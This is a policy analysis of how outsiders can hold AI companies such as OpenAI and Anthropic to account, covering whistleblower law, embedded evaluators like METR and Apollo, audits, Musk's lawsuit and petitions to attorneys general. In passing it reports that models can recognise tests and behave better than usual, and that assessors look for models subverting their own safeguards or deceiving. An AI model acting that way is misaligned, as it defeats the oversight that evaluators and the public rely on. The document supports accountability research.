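Suppose an AI company employee had told Redwood Research about a model design that would make the model's reasoning harder to read. SB 53 would probably not protect that disclosure, even if the danger was real, because the law does not cover disclosures to private research groups. The general whistleblower law does not help either, because it covers only reports to public bodies and to people inside the company who can deal with the problem.

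The three fired employees would have a stronger claim based on what they said inside OpenAI. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that they believe the company punished them for speaking out about safety. If Balesni had warned a manager that a planned design created a specific catastrophic danger, SB 53 could protect the warning. A general remark that readable reasoning was important might not be specific enough.

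A court would then examine OpenAI's motive by asking when the company started its investigation, whether the executives who made the decision knew about any warnings, and how OpenAI had treated other staff who used disappearing messages. A judge might doubt the company's explanation if it had ignored the same conduct by employees who never complained, but it would have a good defence if it had consistently dismissed people for such conduct. Wang's case could depend largely on email records, which should show when she asked for her access to be removed and how soon she reported opening the message.

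Their public letter may make a whistleblower claim harder, because it describes the outside contacts as ordinary work, not as reports of danger. Someone who says she disclosed nothing confidential cannot easily claim that OpenAI fired her for a protected disclosure outside the company. If OpenAI had authorised the contacts, she would do better to argue that she broke no rule, and emails from her managers would then matter more than SB 53.

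The law treats evaluators and officials differently for practical reasons. An attorney general can investigate and sue, and state law limits what the office may reveal. An evaluator's duties to the company usually come from a contract, and the evaluator may also work with the company's competitors. Federal trade-secret law protects someone who reveals a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but it has no such exception for disclosures to private evaluators.

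However, an evaluator may understand the danger better than an official does. An employee who is unsure whether a model's behaviour is dangerous has good reason to ask a specialist before accusing her employer, but the law protects her least when she does. She could go to the attorney general first and suggest an expert for the office to consult, but LawAI says California's agencies still need access to such expertise. SB 53 does not protect evaluators from losing their contract if they report a danger themselves.

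Korbak and his colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. Such rules could also cover which subjects staff may discuss, which messaging apps they may use and who must approve exceptions. An employee would then know before sending a message whether she could be fired for it.

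## Independent assessors inside the companies

An employee who asks an outside specialist about a dangerous model has little legal protection. Since autumn 2026, some of these specialists have worked inside the companies as independent assessors. These are outside organisations that examine a company's models, records or staff under agreed terms. They can see problems long before an investigator with a subpoena would, but they need the company's permission.

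OpenAI has let other organisations test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4 in 2023. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests usually came too late, on the finished model shortly before its launch. They could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. They also miss failures in the company's own procedures, such as a monitoring system that doesn't cover every internal use. Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave better than usual. Apollo hoped to become an embedded assessor itself when it wrote this, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

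### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six people and Anthropic cannot veto their reports. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described pilots with four organisations.

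| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Can speak directly to employees | Can speak to relevant researchers, with limits on publishing what they say |
| Models | Internal tools, with access close to an employee's | Selected models, some of them unreleased |
| Records | Non-public data and documents | Selected training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Scope | Risks from Anthropic's models and its safety practices | A separate set of questions for each assessor |
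| Payment | None for METR's assessment of August to October, apart from free use of Anthropic's models | Transluce takes none; OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for sensitive information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information |
| Publication delay | Anthropic checks the text for redactions first | OpenAI can request a delay |
| Ending it | No law stops Anthropic from ending it | Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months |

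Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes what OpenAI has agreed with each organisation.

- **Apollo Research** is looking for signs that models try to subvert their own safeguards or those of their successors. It will publish two reports.
- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI also intends to let it assess the company's monitoring.
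- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation.
- **Goodfire** studies what happens inside a model as it works. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

Mowshowitz thinks the Goodfire arrangement looks more like contract work than an independent assessment. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

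OpenAI's pilots fall short of Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), NPR called them much more restrictive than employee-level access. Transluce concedes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they get anything beyond the agreed material. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

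Two restrictions on publication could matter a lot, the first of which covers conversations with staff. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored an alarm from the monitoring system. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so, but readers may never learn what the engineer said. Engineers may also be wary of talking to assessors after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn over alleged leaks to an outside group.

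The second is that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about. But the full, unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can halt a release. Transluce can also take a complaint directly to the committee. The public gets less information under these terms than it does from METR's work at Anthropic, but the committee's directors get information that does not depend on the executives they supervise.

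### What METR found at Anthropic

In its first large assessment at Anthropic, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The assessment began on 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced the employee-like access, so it only partly tests the terms announced in October.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks assessing Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to try unreleased models itself. It relied on Anthropic's scores for them, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

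The central measurement uses an index that combines many test results into one score for each model. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. If they had risen by 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 points a year in the later one, progress would be 1.9 times as fast. Knowing when most employees could first use an unreleased model helps place it on the timeline, but outsiders never see that date.

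| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The lower figure for all developers has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look steeper. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to standard tests than its rivals do.

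METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Its rough guess was that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. If Anthropic's rate of progress had risen from 1 to 2, for example, it would have been about 1.2 without AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply as well to messier work. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

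### How inside access corrected the August report

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks from its models. In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

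Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2, so even the difference between 1.97 and 2 matters. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold. It concludes that Anthropic's report understated the acceleration, which no one could have shown from the public version alone.

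METR published its review on 5 November, five days before Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. METR may have had little influence on the timing, since Anthropic had already warned them that it could meet the threshold soon. But a company has a stronger reason to make its private and public reports agree when it knows an outsider will compare them.

METR had already corrected Anthropic in May, when it reviewed the company's February report (METR, 2026). The report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research, and part of its evidence was a staff survey. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too vague, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, partly because of evidence that was not in the report. Anthropic was expected to revise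 the public version. Accountants are familiar with this kind of checking, but until recently nobody outside an AI company could do it.

### What the public still cannot check

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this, and it listed the kinds of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might therefore have drawn a different conclusion from the same data, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

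Redactions had mattered less in the spring for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report noted otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. One company's research speed is more commercially sensitive, so assessors may find it hardest to publish evidence on the subjects where it would be most useful.

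Even the redacted report let other people apply Anthropic's policy themselves. Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full report. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, on a simple extrapolation, less than a year could remain before full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. The redacted evidence might make that timeline look more or less likely.

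On 27 November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company would not provide the full report or the missing information. She accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. That reason serves Anthropic's interests, but people who want AI development to slow down have some reason to agree with it. It is a weaker reason for keeping the evidence from Parliament, which does not build AI models and could read it in confidence. An American attorney general may be more able than a British committee to get the evidence, because an attorney general could subpoena METR's own files, and a confidentiality contract does not usually defeat a subpoena.

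Charnock and colleagues propose public summaries backed by confidential detail, which suggests a better way to divide the evidence. The summaries would cover what a developer's internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge. Anthropic, for example, might publish the date on which each model became available to most staff, the share of its computing power that goes to internal models and the share of those models' work that a person reviews. Test scores for unreleased models could go to a government testing body, which could then repeat METR's calculation. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has also stressed repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

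### Are they like bank examiners?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The daily work is similar. Government examiners at the largest American banks read internal reports, question staff and get to know the business over many months.

Unlike METR, bank examiners have legal powers to use when a bank refuses to cooperate. Federal law lets them look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for up to five years. If Anthropic refuses METR a document, METR can only tell the public that it did not get what it needed.

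Bank regulators can also order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, impose fines of more than $2 million a day for the worst violations and ban an executive from the industry. After Wells Fargo's staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. The limit lasted from 2018 until 2025. An AI regulator with similar powers might forbid a company to train a larger model until it had fixed its monitoring, whereas METR has no power to delay a training run.

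*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) answers "No", arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR says that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing someone they had lived with or dated.

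This criticism is right about leverage but too sweeping about information. METR publicly reported that Anthropic had understated something important, which a captured assessor would have been tempted to leave out. But Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and METR has not yet had to publish a finding that would cost its host billions of dollars.

Bank examiners also have weaknesses that METR does not share. Their reports are confidential, so a bank's customers usually learn nothing from them, whereas METR publishes its conclusions. Examiners' legal powers achieve little if officials don't use them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Carmen Segarra, an examiner who worked inside Goldman Sachs, claimed that the Federal Reserve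 Bank of New York fired her in 2012 because she would not soften a finding about the bank. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit.

### Mandatory audits and who would check the auditors

A legal duty to admit auditors would at least stop a company from ending the arrangement after a bad report. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and a draft federal law would set up a similar system. Neither would let the auditor halt a release, so a government would still need the power to act on what the auditor found.

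In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license private regulators and require every AI company to hire one. The government would set the results the regulators had to achieve and withdraw the licence of any that failed. SB 813, a 2025 California bill that stalled in the legislature, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. An institute founded by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, has proposed four levels of audit, from a review over a limited period to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

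Financial auditing suggests how a government could supervise AI auditors. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a board that registers the auditors of listed companies, inspects samples of their work and can ban them. AI has no comparable body, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

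**Capture.** An auditor may go easy on a company that pays it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and admits that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it also helps businesses adopt Anthropic's models, so it has some interest in their reputation.

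The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. In an experiment with 473 factories, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists randomly assigned auditors to about half of the factories, paid them from a central pool and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limits, and the factories polluted less. Regulators could also assign auditors to AI companies and pay them from a common fund, although repeating an eleven-week study of AI research would be harder than measuring smoke a second time.

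**Secrecy.** Every auditor is another person who might leak a company's secrets, and specialists such as METR and Apollo often work with several rival developers. OpenAI requires its assessors to use a secure environment on its premises, and its terms include "cool off periods" for conflicts of interest. If a law instead let companies redact whatever they liked, they might remove the worrying parts of an audit report before the public saw it. Letting a supervisory board read the full version would reduce this danger, if someone also checked the board.

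**Cost.** METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks, or roughly half a year for one person. Anthropic expects to spend at least $1 billion on evaluation capacity over five years, which is about 0.3% of its annual revenue at the recent rate. The largest developers can afford audits, but smaller ones would find it harder. An audit costing $5 million would take 1% of the revenue of a developer that had just passed $500 million.

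The shortage of qualified people may be a bigger obstacle than the money. METR is already working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If several states and the European Commission also want independent experts, strict conflict-of-interest rules could exclude many of the people who know these systems best, while loose rules would leave the companies to be judged by their former partners.

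## What donors, rivals and public-interest groups can do

Donors, competitors and campaign groups don't have the access that a company gives independent assessors, but some of them can sue, and anyone can write to an attorney general. Suing requires standing, the right to bring that particular claim, and most people who worry about OpenAI's charitable mission don't have it.

### Who can sue over a charity's assets

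State law leaves suits against the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit mainly to the attorney general, because the directors might spend most of their time in court if everyone the nonprofit is meant to benefit could sue them. California's Corporations Code section 5142 also allows suits by the charity itself, its members, officers and directors, people with a contractual or property interest in the assets, and anyone to whom the attorney general grants "relator status".

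The exception for directors grew out of a dispute at a California college of osteopathy. Three of its 26 trustees sued the other 23 for trying to turn it into a conventional medical school. The attorney general had decided that the change would not harm the public interest, and had not given the three permission to sue. Traynor (1964), in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, let their case go ahead. He wrote that the attorney general had used the wrong test, because a charity must use its assets for the purpose for which it received them, not just for any worthwhile purpose. He added that an attorney general may never hear about misconduct that a trustee sees firsthand.

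A board could still try to get rid of a director who sued. Debra Turner sued her four fellow directors at a charitable foundation in 2017, and six months later they left her off the board. Guerrero (2023) held in *Turner v. Victoria* that she could continue her case. The attorney general told the court that he could not "work alone", and California had more than 110,000 registered charities at the time.

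Any of the 11 directors of OpenAI's nonprofit could probably use this rule. If Paul Christiano believed that the other directors were giving away the nonprofit's control of the company, he could sue them, and they could not end the case by voting him off the board. He would also know what they had said in meetings. No OpenAI director appears to have tried this.

A relator is a private person who sues in the state's name with the attorney general's permission. California's general rules for such suits appear to cover charity cases. Under these rules, the relator must promise to pay all the expenses (*Cal. Code Regs. tit. 11 § 6*), and the attorney general can take over the case or dismiss it at any stage (*Cal. Code Regs. tit. 11 § 8*).

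### How Musk got into court

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He left its board in 2018 and later founded xAI. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court, arguing that they had turned a charity into a business for their own benefit.

Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, asked California's attorney general for permission to sue on the state's behalf as relators. The office refused in April 2025, two months after Musk bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit. MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025) quotes the office's view that he appeared to want the charitable assets "for his own use", whereas a relator normally has no personal stake in the outcome. The office declined to reconsider in June, according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI*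 (2025).

Musk therefore had to rely on his own standing as a donor. Fortune (2024) described donors' attempts to reclaim their money, or to change how a charity uses it, as "typically doomed". OpenAI argued that Musk had no right to sue over a gift he had already made. It also pointed out that he had given most of the money through donor-advised funds, accounts whose managers legally own the money, while the donor can only advise on where to send it.

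Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments in January 2026 (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw). She held that someone who creates a charitable trust has a special interest in seeing the charity follow the trust's terms. An older legal guide that California courts once followed said such a donor could not sue merely as the donor, but its 2012 replacement said the donor could. She also thought that barring suits by donors who used intermediaries would leave almost nobody to enforce many charitable trusts.

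The ruling helps only donors who attached a purpose to their gift. Giving a university $1,000 for whatever it needs does not create a trust, but giving it $1,000 for cancer research may. Musk said he had given on the condition that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly. The judge left a jury to decide whether he had set those conditions.

She had called this question a "toss-up" in March 2025, when she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But Fortune (2025) reported that she indicated she would be inclined to stop the company from leaving the nonprofit's control if Musk's gifts had created a trust. OpenAI abandoned that part of its plan two months later. The risk of losing in court may have contributed, though both attorneys general were also pressing the company.

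### A verdict about dates

Four claims against OpenAI and its founders survived the January ruling: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud (a breach of a special duty of trust) and unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit). A claim that Microsoft had knowingly helped them also survived. Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*).

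He still sought more than $180 billion, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the reversal of the restructuring, according to Capital Brief. The Decoder (2026) put the sum at $134 billion.

On 18 May 2026, after a trial of about three weeks, the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Microsoft won on the same ground.

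Musk had three years to bring his main claim. He sued in August 2024, so he was too late if he knew, or should have known, about the alleged breach before August 2021. He said he had learned the full story only in 2023, when Microsoft announced a $10 billion investment. But Altman had sent him the terms of the new for-profit company in August 2018, and in September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

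The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing, as The Decoder noted, and never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, went further than the verdict form when he told the Daily Journal that they had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts". Musk announced an appeal to the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge expected him to have difficulty because appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact, and she saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for this jury's finding, according to Fortune (2026). The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet.

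Musk lost because he sued too late, but the state may still have time. California's attorney general normally has ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so the office could file a claim about OpenAI's 2019 changes until 2029. Its promise not to object to the 2025 restructuring would be a bigger obstacle than the deadline.

### What the lawsuit made public

Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI, but outsiders learned more about the company's early decisions from it than from any official investigation so far. His lawyers could demand internal messages and question executives under oath. The most revealing material appeared in the January ruling or at the trial.

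| Evidence | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|
| Brockman's private notes, 2017 | He wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and wondered what would take him to $1 billion |
| An email from Microsoft's technology chief, 2018 | He doubted that OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans |
| OpenAI's testimony about 2019 | The nonprofit moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property to the for-profit company |
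| Microsoft's 2019 investment terms | Microsoft could receive up to $20 billion on its first $1 billion |
| Plans that Altman shared with Microsoft, 2022 | One aim was to remove the nonprofit from formal control, more than two years before the public heard of such a plan |

Some of this evidence changes how OpenAI's other statements read. In May 2025 the company told California's attorney general that the nonprofit had transferred "certain assets" in 2019 in return for a stake of equal value. The testimony is compatible with that statement, but few readers would have guessed that "certain assets" meant nearly all of the nonprofit's technology. Altman had likewise told Musk in 2019 that investors understood they "should never expect a profit", but the judge found no evidence that he had told Musk how high the limit on their profits was.

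Brockman's notes call for more caution. He wrote them for himself during a quarrel over who would run OpenAI, and in other entries he worried about treating Musk unfairly. They are good evidence that he was thinking about money and a for-profit company while reassuring Musk about the nonprofit, but they don't show what the board intended.

Others soon used the evidence from Musk's case against OpenAI, including Florida in its own lawsuit. The trial also produced Kolter's testimony about the safety committee. But Musk's lawyers were looking for evidence of broken promises to a donor and had little reason to ask how OpenAI tests its models, so the public learned less about that.

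Few plaintiffs could do the same. This case took almost two years and large teams of lawyers, and most lawsuits settle before trial. Companies often produce documents on condition that they stay confidential. The judge in this case agreed to keep some material secret, but said she would reconsider if either side used it at trial.

Musk was also a competitor, so a victory for him could have damaged OpenAI without helping the public. He originally asked the court to make OpenAI publish its GPT-4 research, which Fortune pointed out would have helped xAI. In February 2018 he had proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow". According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, OpenAI's lawyers called the lawsuit a tactic to slow a rival, which Musk denied. His motives don't make the documents any less genuine, but those motives would have mattered more in a settlement, because a rival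 can drop a good claim in exchange for something only the rival wants.

### Petitions to the attorneys general

Groups without standing to sue tried to persuade officials to act for them. Weissman's group, Public Citizen, began writing to California's attorney general in January 2024, nine months before news of the restructuring plan. In *Follow Up Letter to California Attorney General on OpenAI's Nonprofit Status*, Weissman argued that the state should dissolve the nonprofit and give its assets to other charities if it no longer served its purpose. The group later sent another letter that relied on claims in Musk's first lawsuit, according to its *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*.

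The largest effort came from EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition that wanted a settlement like Blue Cross's. The coalition set out its case in San Francisco Foundation's 29-page *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025), dated 9 April. Later that month, former OpenAI employees and prominent AI researchers signed an open letter, published by Not For Private Gain, asking both attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control.

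OpenAI answered the petition on 15 May, ten days after it had announced that the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) used that announcement as its main defence, since the petitioners now wanted the state to stop a "conversion" that the company was no longer planning. It made three further arguments:

- The nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly its shares in the business, and nobody had diverted those.
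- A charity may own a business that makes other people rich. The Mozilla Foundation, for example, owns the company that makes the Firefox browser.
- The Blue Cross comparison failed because California has special laws for health charities that become businesses.

OpenAI also complained that the petitioners' arguments echoed those of competitors who would profit from its downfall. This was partly true. In December 2024 Meta had asked California to stop the restructuring and warned that startups might get a charity's tax breaks until they began to make money, according to The Markup (2025). Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation made almost the same argument about taxes to CalMatters a year later. Musk's lawyer had asked both states to let outsiders bid for the nonprofit's stake, the NZ Herald reported. But a rival can make a sound argument for selfish reasons, and OpenAI did not show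 that any rival had written the petition.

The final terms gave the groups part of what they wanted.

| Demand | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Keep the nonprofit in control | Mostly met, through its right to appoint the company's directors |
| Put the mission ahead of profit | Met only for safety and security |
| Have someone independent value the charitable assets | Delaware hired its own bank, but the coalition was still asking California for a valuation in 2026 |
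| Give the assets to charities independent of OpenAI | Not met |

The groups' influence on this is hard to judge. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) calls the coalition "one of the driving forces" behind California's investigation and OpenAI's change of plan. OpenAI credited talks with civic leaders as well as with the two attorneys general. The board changed course less than four weeks after the petition, which is consistent with the groups having had some influence. But Delaware had been reviewing the deal for six months by then, and the judge in Musk's case had made her comments in March. The petitions probably helped most by showing the attorneys general, who are both elected, that many people cared about the outcome. EyesOnOpenAI did not win its most important demand, which was for a fully independent charity.

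In May 2026 the coalition used evidence from Musk's trial to ask Bonta to reopen the deal. It cited text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives, which it said raised questions about whether Microsoft had chosen OpenAI's directors. It also suggested that OpenAI had withheld important facts during the negotiations. That could matter because California had agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete. Notes from 2017 would not prove that the company misled the state in 2025, so the coalition would need more recent evidence. Bonta does not appear to have reopened the deal.

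Companies can petition officials too. In April 2026, weeks before the trial, OpenAI asked both attorneys general to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). The Sacramento Bee reported that the letter accused Musk of colluding with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. An official can ignore any of these letters without giving a reason, and the sender usually has no right to appeal.

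### The Midas Project's complaints about SB 53

Some groups look for broken rules and report them to officials. The Midas Project, a small nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times in 2026.

The Midas Project's first complaint, in February, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that OpenAI rated as a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's safety framework required special safeguards for such models against deception and sabotage, and the group said the company appeared not to have used them. OpenAI replied that it needed them only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that this one could not. It accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026).

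The September complaint is easier to check. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, which SB 53 requires. In it, the company promised to assess each new model for four dangers (hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign the model one of three risk tiers for each danger. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI has published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

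OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and described the newer one as explaining how its practices fit specific legal requirements. This answer is weak on loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess at all. OpenAI released two of the three models in the weeks around the Hugging Face break-in.

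The missing tiers still don't prove a violation. OpenAI may have assigned them privately, and a court would have to decide whether the framework required it to publish them. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, so OpenAI could be in violation even if it did assign the tiers. The attorney general could find out whether it did by asking for the tiers and the dates staff assigned them.

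If a court counted one violation for each model, the largest possible fine would be $3 million. The attorney general does not appear to have announced any action on the complaint. But the Midas Project needed no whistleblower or subpoena, because once a company has to publish its promises and its test results, anyone can compare them and notice that something is missing. Such a comparison would not catch a company that published a tier it had never properly worked out.

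### Ballot proposals

Californians can also pass a law without the legislature. Supporters needed about 547,000 valid signatures to put an ordinary law on the ballot in November 2026, and collecting that many usually costs millions of dollars.

The California Charitable Assets Protection Act, proposed in late 2025, would have let the state revisit restructurings like OpenAI's after they closed. This would have given critics another way to attack a deal that both attorneys general had just accepted. The proposal does not appear to have reached the ballot.

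A proposal on children's safety came closer. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, filed a measure on chatbots in October 2025, after Newsom vetoed a similar bill. OpenAI responded with a competing measure. In January 2026 the two agreed on a joint version, and OpenAI pledged $10 million to support it. They later set it aside and turned to the legislature.

The threat of a vote was therefore enough to make OpenAI negotiate. But a rich company can respond to such a threat with a measure of its own. OpenAI could afford to campaign for one, so Common Sense Media had to choose between an expensive contest and a compromise.

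### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Musk's lawsuit also let OpenAI demand documents from people outside the case. In 2025 it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation and Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws.

Encode supported SB 53. Its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to his home one evening in August. According to Calvin, the company wanted his private messages about the bill, including those with legislators and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for a list of everyone he had spoken to about its restructuring, including journalists. Both men denied that Musk funded their groups, and they saw the subpoenas as an attempt to intimidate critics.

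Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief in support of Musk's case. The company wanted to know who funded such groups and whether they were working with Musk. Kwon called subpoenas a normal part of a lawsuit, but Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

OpenAI had a fair reason to ask about money from Musk, who was both suing it and competing with it. That reason doesn't cover messages about SB 53, a bill that had no bearing on whether Musk's donations had created a trust. A subpoena can do harm even if a judge later narrows it. Answering one may take weeks of a lawyer's time, which a company like OpenAI could easily afford but a group with a handful of staff might not. And a former employee who knows that OpenAI might obtain her messages has a good reason not to write to its critics.
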